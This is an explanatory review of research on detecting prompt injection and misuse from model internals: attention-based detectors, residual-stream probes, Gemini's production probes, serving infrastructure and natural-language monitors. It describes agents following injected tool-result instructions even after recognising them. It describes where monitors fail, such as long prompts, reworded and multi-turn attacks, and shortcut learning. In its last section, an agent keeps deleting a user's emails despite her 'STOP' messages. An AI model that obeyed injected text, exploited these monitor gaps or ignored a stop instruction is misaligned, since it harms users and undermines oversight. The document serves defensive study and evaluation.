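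In an invented example, the instruction receives on average 60% of a head's attention in normal prompts and 30% in attacked ones, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 points. The rule keeps the head because 60 − 12 = 48 is greater than 30 + 16 = 46. If both standard deviations were 5 points, the rule would reject the head because 40 is less than 50, even though the average drop is the same. Suppose that the rule keeps three heads, the threshold is 45%, and a user asks an assistant to summarise an email. If the instruction receives 35%, 28% and 42% of the three heads' attention, the focus score is the average, 35%, and the detector flags the email.

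Hung and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Attention Tracker's AUROC was 0.99 to 1.00 on one benchmark and 0.97 to 0.99 on another. Two detectors that read only the text were less consistent. One scored 0.69 on the first benchmark and 0.90 on the second, and the other scored 0.97 and 0.75. Averaging over every attention head in Llama 3 8B, instead of only the selected heads, lowered Attention Tracker's AUROC on the second benchmark from 0.99 to 0.82.

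Hung and colleagues also reported that the chosen heads work across datasets and that the length of the outside text has little effect on the focus score. Both claims matter for agents, whose tools can return long and varied text.

### From short prompts to agent tasks

Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested these claims on the same five models in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*. Kawasaki works at HiddenLayer, an AI security company that sponsored the research, and Lee works at Oregon State University. One of their four datasets, deepset, contains short prompts and was also used in the original tests. Two others, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, hide injections in tool results. In AgentDojo, an agent uses tools to carry out tasks such as banking. The fourth, LLMail-Inject, is a collection of attacks on an email assistant.

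Kawasaki and Lee also developed a weighted version of the detector, AttnDA. It uses every head and gives each one a weight of approximately

$$w_h = \frac{\mu_{\text{attack}} - \mu_{\text{normal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{normal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{attack}}}$$

It then multiplies each head's focus on the instruction by this weight and adds up the results. A higher total indicates an attack. In the invented example, the head whose focus falls from 60% to 30% has a weight of −0.30/0.0025, or −120. A head whose focus rose from 40% to 45% with the same spread would have a weight of +20, whereas Attention Tracker would ignore that head.

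The table gives the average AUROC over the five models. "Simple sentences" means training on the kind of data that Hung and colleagues used to choose attention heads.

| Test data | Attention Tracker, simple sentences | AttnDA, simple sentences | Attention Tracker, same dataset | AttnDA, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
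| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Attention Tracker performed close to chance on AgentDojo, even when Kawasaki and Lee chose its attention heads using AgentDojo tasks. AttnDA scored 0.94 when trained on those tasks, but only 0.62 to 0.65 when trained on any of the other data.

One likely reason is the length of the tool results. A long result can draw attention away from the user's instruction whether or not it contains an injection. In the invented example, a harmless document that lowered the focus score to 40% would set off the alarm. AgentDojo prompts are much longer than those in deepset, and in Llama 3 8B the focus scores of clean and attacked prompts largely overlapped. But AgentDojo also differs from the other datasets in structure, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the problem comes from length alone. Hung and colleagues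 had varied the length of the text, but not with the long, structured results that an agent's tools return.

In Qwen2 1.5B, 42% of the heads shifted in the opposite direction, giving the instruction a larger share of attention when an AgentDojo task contained an injection. These heads held 27% of AttnDA's total squared weight, compared with at most 3.6% on the other datasets. Attention Tracker's selection rule excludes them all. The weights AttnDA learned from AgentDojo had little in common with those it learned from the other datasets, which helps explain why training on other data worked so poorly.

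The AgentDojo results come from only 51 samples, which Kawasaki and Lee divided between training and testing. The 95% interval for AttnDA's score of 0.94 runs from 0.84 to 1.00. The whole interval is well above Attention Tracker's 0.62, but it doesn't include the uncertainty from training on so few examples. When Kawasaki and Lee resampled the training data, about a quarter of the heads in Qwen2 1.5B did not shift in a consistent direction.

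### Recognising an injection and following it anyway

A much larger study of AgentDojo, *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used the residual stream instead of attention weights. The researchers trained "exposure probes" that estimate, just before an agent's next turn, whether the latest tool result contains an injection, regardless of whether the agent will follow it. They work at Tsinghua University, Nanyang Technological University and the companies MatrixOrigin and SiliconProspect AI.

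Dong and colleagues trained the probes on tens of thousands of turns per model and tested them on new types of task, attack and agent instruction. Across eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the layer that did best on the test data. Still, neighbouring layers usually gave similar results, and random directions in the same internal states scored only 0.46 to 0.59 on average.

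The researchers then examined 634 turns from Qwen3 8B in which the probe had correctly flagged an injection. Another language model read the agent's reasoning and its next action. In 47.0% of the turns, the agent recognised the risk in its reasoning but did not respond safely. In 30.9%, the reasoning never discussed the risk, and in 22.1%, the agent recognised the injection and acted safely. These percentages are not typical of all models, because Qwen3 8B was the most vulnerable of the eight and the turns came from especially difficult settings. Still, they show that a model can detect an injection, even mention it, and then follow it. Similarly, Yin and colleagues' detector found signs of harm in requests that the model went on to answer.

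Probes were worse at predicting whether an attack would eventually succeed than at detecting exposure. In Qwen3 8B, probes trained to predict success scored 0.83 to 0.89 on new data, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for exposure probes. An agent's later steps also affect the outcome, so the information needed to predict it may not yet exist when the probe reads the model's state.

When the exposure probe detected an injection, Dong and colleagues inserted a short warning at the start of the agent's reasoning, and again on each of the next three turns. On difficult tasks, successful attacks fell from 47.2% to 2.9% in Qwen3 8B and from 34.6% to zero in Qwen3.5 27B. Inserting the warning at every turn stopped about as many attacks, so the probe's main benefit was avoiding unnecessary warnings. Without attacks, Qwen3 8B completed 69% of its tasks when the probe controlled the warning and 54% when the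 warning was always present.

### Successful and failed injections

Gupta and Tembey, both of the AI security company Operant AI, tested whether detectors respond differently to successful and failed injections. They gave 2,000 injected prompts to each of two open models, Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B, and had another model judge whether each response followed the injection. They then compared the successful and failed injections separately with the same 1,000 clean prompts.

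They adapted five methods to this test: Attention Tracker, the exposure probe, a probe for role confusion, a classifier that uses readouts from the Jacobian lens, and PIShield. PIShield probes the residual stream at the last token, and its training labels record only whether a prompt contains an injection. None of the five methods was trained on examples labelled by whether the injection succeeded. The table gives AUROC.

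| Detector | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Gupta and Tembey explain the pattern by distinguishing recognition from influence. A model recognises injected text when its internal state represents the text as suspicious or as conflicting with its task, and the text has influence when it shapes the response. The model may easily recognise and therefore reject a crude injection, while a subtle one may cause little suspicion and have more influence. PIShield and the Jacobian lens seem to respond more to recognition. Attention Tracker comes closer to measuring influence, because it measures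 how far the model draws on the outside text instead of its instruction just before it answers.

The successful and failed injections were different texts, however, so they may also have differed in length, wording or type. For Gemma, 234 of the 569 successful injections were revisions of failed ones, and the revisions all followed the same pattern, which a detector might have responded to. For Qwen, only 53 of the 800 successes were revisions, and Attention Tracker's gap was just as large, so the revisions are unlikely to be the main explanation for the gap.

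Gautam and colleagues found no similar gap in attention between successful and failed jailbreaks, but they measured attention from the request's tokens, across many heads. Attention Tracker measures attention from the last token in a few selected heads, where a link between attention and the model's response should be easier to find.

The choice of detector depends on what the operator wants to find. Across all the injections, Attention Tracker and PIShield both scored 0.79 on Qwen, but on Gemma PIShield scored 0.94 and Attention Tracker 0.71. PIShield would therefore be the better choice on Gemma for finding tampered documents, even though Attention Tracker ranked the successful attacks higher.

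### Predicting which injections will succeed

A direct way to detect influence is to train a probe on the outcomes of attacks. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, did this with the share of attention that each head gives to the instruction:

$$\rho = \frac{M(\text{instruction})}{M(\text{instruction}) + M(\text{outside text})}$$

Researchers from the City University of Macau and Qilu University of Technology trained an existence probe to detect injections and a breach probe to predict whether the model would follow them. Their detector, BASIS, rejects a prompt only if both probes give it a high score.

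Across six models and four tasks, the existence probe had an AUROC of 1.000 for detecting injections. The same probe scored 0.707 at predicting which injections would succeed, while the breach probe scored 0.953. A single probe trained to separate successful attacks from everything else scored 0.949, so most of the improvement came from training on outcomes and little from using two probes.

The perfect score for detecting injections is weak evidence of performance on harder cases, because every attack in the main tests asked for a fixed phrase and ended with the same sentence, which the clean prompts lacked. That sentence doesn't explain the breach probe's success, since the probe had to distinguish between attacks that all contained it.

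The two probes also relied on different heads. In Qwen3 8B, the existence probe used about ten heads for each task, and most of them attended less to the instruction during an attack. The breach probe used 100 to 300 heads, and in about half of them, a larger share of attention on the instruction counted as a sign that the attack had succeeded. So even for detecting influence, measuring only a fall in attention to the instruction misses useful information.

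A detector that predicts whether an injection will succeed lets an assistant continue its work when the injection is harmless in practice. Qin and colleagues asked Qwen3 8B to classify the sentiment of 500 texts with injections. The model ignored 322 of the injections with a basic instruction and all 500 with the most protective one. Attention Tracker would have rejected all of these texts. With the basic instruction, BASIS rejected 12.4% of the texts that the model could handle safely and missed successful attacks in 1.6% of all attempts. With the most protective instruction, both figures were zero.

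Results were worse for translation with the larger Qwen3 32B. Depending on the instruction, BASIS rejected 22% to 38% of the texts that the model could handle safely, and 6% to 19% of all attempted attacks succeeded without BASIS detecting them. Translation may be harder because the model has to translate the injected text without following the instructions in it.

The breach probe can also help developers compare instructions before they release a product. Qin and colleagues averaged its predictions for each of 144 combinations of model, task and instruction, and the resulting robustness scores had a rank correlation of −0.99 with the actual rate of successful attacks. Moving the instruction into the system message often made attacks more likely to succeed. Repeating the task after the outside text and warning the model to ignore any instructions in that text lowered the success rate by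 30 to 70 percentage points in most cases.

### Reconciling the two October studies

In October 2026, Kawasaki and Lee reported an AUROC of 0.57 for Attention Tracker, while Gupta and Tembey reported scores as high as 0.949. The results differ partly because Kawasaki and Lee counted every injection as an attack, including any that the model would have ignored, whereas Gupta and Tembey's highest scores were for successful injections only.

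This difference probably does not explain the whole gap. Attention Tracker scored 0.64 to 0.69 on failed injections in Gupta and Tembey's test, so it should score above 0.57 on AgentDojo tasks even if every injection in them failed. With so few samples, though, chance could account for some of the remaining gap.

The prompt format is another likely cause. Gupta and Tembey put each task and its outside text into a single prompt with clear labels, and their clean prompts had the same layout. In AgentDojo, the outside text is a long tool result, which can draw attention away from the instruction even when the text is clean. The two studies also used different models.

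Together, the studies suggest that attention is a good signal of influence when the prompt is short and clearly divided. It is still uncertain whether this holds in long agent tasks, because Kawasaki and Lee did not separate successful injections from failed ones. Researchers could find out by repeating the AgentDojo test with many more tasks and recording what the agent did in each.

### Shortcuts in the training data

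A probe can score well without detecting what its designers intended. If every injected example in the training data is longer than the clean ones, a probe may learn to detect length. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, found a clear case of this with an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen. Their probe separated visible injections from clean screens with an AUROC of 0.998. When they compared the injections with scrambled text, the AUROC was 0.489, no better than guessing, and the scrambled text received a slightly higher average score (0.997 against 0.966). The probe had apparently learned to detect something about the added text other than its meaning.

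Kawasaki and Lee found similar signs in a probe of the last layer's residual stream. When trained on LLMail-Inject, the probe scored 0.99 on that dataset but only 0.54 to 0.59 on the other three. They suggest that the residual stream contains more information about particular words than attention weights do, and that a probe with thousands of inputs can easily fit such details. AttnDA, which has one input per attention head, averaged 0.79 on datasets it had not been trained on, compared with 0.58 for the residual-stream probe.

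Larger training sets seem to help probes work in new settings. As Dong and colleagues trained the exposure probe for Qwen3 8B on more examples, the gap between its scores on training data and on new settings shrank. Its score on new settings was 0.91 with 256 examples and 0.98 with the full set. It also scored 0.965 on about 15,000 turns from two other agent benchmarks. But in Gupta and Tembey's test, exposure probes trained on AgentDojo had an overall AUROC of only 0.84 on Qwen and 0.68 on Gemma. That test used single prompts without tool calls, a format absent from the probes' training data.

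A probe that performs almost as well on new data as on old data may still rely on a shortcut that works on both. To learn what the probes detect, Dong and colleagues compared their scores with how strongly each model endorsed 128 descriptions of its situation. For Qwen3 8B, the scores best matched the description that a tool's output contained a directive about how the model should respond. The more general description, that there was a risk of prompt injection, was not the best match for any of the eight models. A probe that responds to directives might also flag harmless ones, such as a hotel's email asking guests to reply with their arrival time.

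Detectors generally become less reliable when attackers adapt to them, and few studies have tested this with attacks aimed directly at the detector.

### The cost of reading attention

Hung and colleagues say Attention Tracker adds almost no computation, because the model computes its attention weights anyway. But reading or editing these weights requires a slower implementation that keeps a full table of every token's attention to every other token for each head.

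In Kawasaki and Lee's test, this raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for a prompt of 2,048 tokens. The tables grow with the square of the prompt's length, so a prompt twice as long would need about four times as much extra memory, or roughly 32 gigabytes. Memory limits also led Kawasaki and Lee to use only two of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. A probe of the residual stream, the kind of detector some companies already run on deployed models, needed only 2.2 gigabytes in total.

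Much of this overhead is avoidable, because Attention Tracker and AttnDA use only the last token's attention. For 2,048 tokens, the full tables of Qwen2 1.5B's 336 heads contain about 1.4 billion attention weights, while the rows for the last token contain about 690,000. Kawasaki and Lee suggest computing only those rows, but have not yet built this.

Some newer models have fewer attention weights to read. Qwen3.6 35B, one of the models in Gupta and Tembey's study, is a hybrid that uses full attention in only every fourth layer. Attention Tracker still found 19 suitable heads in those ten layers, and reached its highest score for successful injections on this model. But it cannot read how the other layers combine information from different tokens, so an injection could influence the answer through them without changing the attention weights it reads.

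## Evidence from deployed systems

A detector in a real product has to use little enough compute to check every prompt, even though prompts can be up to a million tokens long and almost all are harmless. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind approached this problem with probes designed to detect when users seek help with cyberattacks from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

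Such prompts are hard to detect because legitimate ones look much the same. A student may ask how a famous data breach happened, and a programmer may ask the model to check code for security holes. A second language model could screen every prompt, but one about as capable as Gemini might double the cost of running it. A probe is far cheaper because it reuses internal states that Gemini computes anyway. It reads the residual stream at one middle layer, scores each token, and combines these scores into one for the whole prompt.

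### How a long prompt hides a short attack

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts and conversations. They then tested the probes on long prompts in which a request appeared before, after or between entire codebases. The harmless versions of these long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The simplest probe averages the token scores. If $z_j$ is the score of token *j* in a prompt of *n* tokens, the result is

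$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j$$

Suppose a probe scores each token of a harmful request 4 and every other token −1, and flags a prompt when the average score is positive. A 20-token request in a 50-token prompt gives an average of (80 − 30)/50 = 1, so the probe flags the prompt. In a 10,000-token prompt, the same request gives (80 − 9,980)/10,000 = −0.99, so the probe does not flag the prompt, even though the request's tokens still score 4 each.

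An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns which tokens to weight more heavily and distributes the weight with a softmax, much as an attention head does. Longer text therefore dilutes its weights in the same way.

Taking the highest token score instead of the average avoids dilution but makes false alarms much more likely on long prompts. If one in 100,000 harmless tokens scores high by accident, a 1,000-token prompt contains 0.01 such tokens on average, and a 900,000-token prompt contains nine.

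The design that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests combines the two approaches. It takes a weighted average within every stretch of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest result:

$$\text{score} = \max_{t}\ \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j z_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

The weights $a_j$ are part of the probe and are unrelated to Gemini's attention weights. If the weights are equal, one stray token that scores 4 and nine tokens that score −1 have an average of −0.5, which does not trigger an alarm. Ten harmful tokens in a row that each score 4 have an average of 4, however long the rest of the prompt is.

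The table shows how these designs and two language models did on the long prompts. The last column combines errors on nine test sets, with a false alarm on an ordinary prompt weighted ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
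| Probe, highest score | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much, partly because the internal states no longer fit in the processors' memory. Another comparison confirms that averaging caused most of the misses. Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe in the usual way, but when they ran it they took the highest scores instead of averaging them. The probe then missed none of the long attacks but raised false alarms on 44% of the long harmless prompts.

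Kramár and colleagues also searched for probe designs automatically. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, to try about 2,500 designs, starting from an attention probe. Both designs they picked from the results also relied on maximum scores, and the better one performed about as well as the ten-token design.

### What the probes still miss

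The ten-token probe's weighted error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But this measure gives so much weight to false alarms that it is a poor guide to how many attacks are missed. The probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, compared with 14% for Flash. It also missed 42% of attacks that another model had reworded to disguise them, twice as many as Flash. On a collection of known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

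Since the probe and the language model make different mistakes, Kramár and colleagues combined them. The combined system uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high, and sends all other prompts to the language model. Sending about 8% of the prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either detector alone, and a combination could beat Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost. But the margins of error are wide, and they overlap for most settings.

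Google now uses probes to detect cyberattack misuse in public versions of Gemini, and these findings informed the probes' design. The published error rates come from test sets, so they don't measure how many real attacks the probes stop. The probes in the study read only user input, not Gemini's output. Anthropic published a strikingly similar design in the same month, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of new research.

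### Rare attacks and second checks

Kramár and colleagues penalise false alarms so heavily because real attacks are rare. Suppose that a detector catches 90% of attacks, raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless inputs, and one input in 10,000 is an attack. Among a million inputs there are 100 attacks, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless inputs. The chance that an alert is right is therefore

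$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

An operator who blocked every flagged input would turn away about 111 innocent users for each attack stopped. Catching all 100 attacks would barely help, since only 1% of the alerts would then be real attacks. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise that share to about 8%.

A second check can help much more, and it only has to examine the 10,089 flagged inputs. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it confirms 81 of the 90 attacks and about 100 of the false alarms. This makes 45% of the alerts correct, but the system misses nine more attacks. The operator could offset some of these misses by making the first check more sensitive, because the second would remove most of the extra false alarms.

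Two checks rarely fail independently, though. A harmless question about computer security may trigger both. Flash wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless prompts that security experts had picked because they resembled attacks. If all the first detector's false alarms were of this kind, the second check would also flag about 1,400 of them, and only about 5% of the final alerts would be correct. A second check helps most when it uses different evidence. If the first check is a probe of the model's internal state, for example, the second could use the text itself or the user's earlier behaviour.

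An operator can tolerate many false alarms if an alert only triggers another automatic check, but few if it closes someone's account.

### Running probes on live traffic

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library from the company Wrynx for moving probes from the laboratory into the software that serves a model to its users. Those who adopt the library supply their own probes.

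To save time, a server processes tokens from many users together, and the mixture changes at every step. In one step, rows 1 to 5 of the model's internal state might hold five tokens of Ann's prompt, and row 6 one token of Ben's answer. In the next step the model starts writing Ann's answer, so Ann has only row 1 and Ben has moved to row 2. A probe that still treated row 2 as Ann's would be reading Ben's conversation. Undercurrent therefore works out at each step which request and token each row belongs to.

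A probe can also read the wrong vector. With Llama models on vLLM, the serving engine Khatri worked with, the obvious place to read gives the output of one small network instead of the residual stream. The probe would still run, but it would produce meaningless scores. Khatri's tests compare the captured vectors with those from a simpler system and allow a difference of at most 0.1%.

The operator also has to choose between stopping an answer in time and keeping the service fast. Undercurrent can run a probe inline, so that the model doesn't generate the next token until the probe returns a result. On vLLM, this delays every user whose tokens are in the same batch, and at least one more token usually appears before the answer stops. The operator must also decide beforehand whether to continue the answer or cut it off if the probe takes too long. Continuing lets unchecked text through, while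 cutting it off makes every technical fault look like an attack.

The probe can instead run alongside the model and read from a queue. This does not slow the answer, but a slow probe falls behind. Khatri tested one that took about twice as long per token as the model. When the library discarded what the probe could not handle, the probe missed about half of the internal states. When the model had to wait for the probe, it wrote at less than half its normal speed.

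The probes themselves can add little delay. In Khatri's test of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a laptop processor, eight small classifiers added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or about 2.7% of the time the model took. Commercial models run on graphics processors, where each token takes much less time, so the same probes would take up a larger share of it, which Khatri has not measured. The vLLM version is also experimental, and Khatri has validated it only with models that run in a single process, whereas operators usually split large models over several.

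Khatri warns that a probe "should never be the sole safety control", since it may rely on shortcuts and may fail after an update to the model or its prompts. Probes also raise a privacy question, because the internal states they read derive from what users wrote. Khatri recommends that operators disclose what they monitor.

### Monitors that write sentences

A probe answers one question that its designers chose in advance. Anthropic has also developed tools that describe a model's internal state in ordinary sentences, which could reveal problems nobody thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to read. One copy receives a residual-stream vector *h* and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to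 reconstruct the vector. Training makes the error of the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ as small as possible:

$$\text{error} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h}(\text{description}) \rVert^2\right]$$

A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the vectors. Accurate reconstruction doesn't require the sentences to be readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text and then penalised them for drifting too far from normal language.

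The tool helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Its descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

The descriptions can also be false. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the tool may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. A monitor that must decide within seconds has less opportunity than an investigator with plenty of time to apply these findings and check the result by other means.

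Anthropic nevertheless uses monitors based on such tools in production, according to its interpretability team's December update (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey adds that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The compute they need is another reason to use them selectively. In the design of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the copy that writes the descriptions is as large as the model, so describing every token would take far more compute than producing the answer. These tools seem better suited to examining the few cases that a less compute-intensive probe has flagged.

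Lindsey argues that such tools are becoming more urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Pre-release audits with the Jacobian lens serve the same need. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) points out that many monitoring techniques are new, and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

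### Safeguards in long conversations

Long inputs weaken a model's own safeguards as well as its detectors. OpenAI acknowledged this in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), a statement about users in distress, while it faced a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The press report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* quotes OpenAI's admission that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many more messages give an answer that breaks its safety rules.

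OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described new training for such cases. In internal tests with long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% where the risk was suicide or self-harm and by 16% where it was harm to others. OpenAI does not give the rates before and after, so it is unclear how many failures remain. The tests also used conversations designed to be difficult rather than a typical sample of what users write.

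As part of the update, a separate model writes short factual notes about warning signs in earlier conversations. ChatGPT can use these notes later if there is a serious safety concern. In effect, they replace a long history with a few sentences about the relevant part. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports a related weakness in models that work alone for hours or days. OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions during these long runs. When the company trained a model specifically to remember them, the model kept to its intended behaviour for longer.

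Dilution of attention would explain all of these failures, since a rule at the start of a conversation competes with more and more text. But none of the reports includes measurements of attention, and other explanations fit equally well. Developers may have trained the models mostly on short conversations. A model may also continue in the tone of its earlier replies, so each small concession makes the next one more likely. And in some conversations no single message is alarming, so the model has to connect several remarks, which is difficult even if it attends to all of them. The improvements after training don't show which explanation is correct, because training can change a model's attention and much else.

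Researchers could identify why the Gemini probe missed attacks because it stopped missing them when they changed how it combined its scores. To test a chatbot in a similar way, researchers would take conversations in which a safeguard failed, increase the model's attention to the original rule without changing the text, and see whether the safe answer returned. They would also need to compare these with equally long conversations about harmless subjects, to separate the effect of length from that of content. Only a company with access to both the model's internals and the conversations could run this test.

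### An agent that lost its instruction

In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Yue had told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. These instructions had worked well on a small test inbox.

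According to Yue, whom the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. In compaction, an agent's software replaces older parts of the conversation with a shorter summary to make room for new text. Yue wrote that the instruction to wait was lost in the process. This is the user's own account, and no published investigation has confirmed it.

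If the account is right, the failure was in the summary, which left the instruction out of the model's input, and not in the model's attention. Attention steering could not have helped, because it multiplies the odds that an instruction already has. A large bias can therefore raise an instruction that has only 0.1% of the attention, but it cannot restore one that is missing from the input. The fix would have to be in the software around the model, which could exempt standing instructions from compaction and insert them again after each summary. It could also refuse to delete anything without the user's approval, whatever the model has read.

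A detector that measures the share of attention going to the instruction would have a similar problem. It could report that the share had fallen to zero only if it kept its own record of the instruction. A detector for attacks would find nothing, because there was no attacker and the emails need not have contained any instructions.

Compaction also doesn't explain everything. Within four minutes, Yue sent the agent messages such as "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept deleting. These messages were recent and short, so summarization and dilution don't obviously explain why the agent didn't stop. The software may have delivered them to the model too late, or the model may have read them and continued with its task. Yue eventually had to stop the agent in person.
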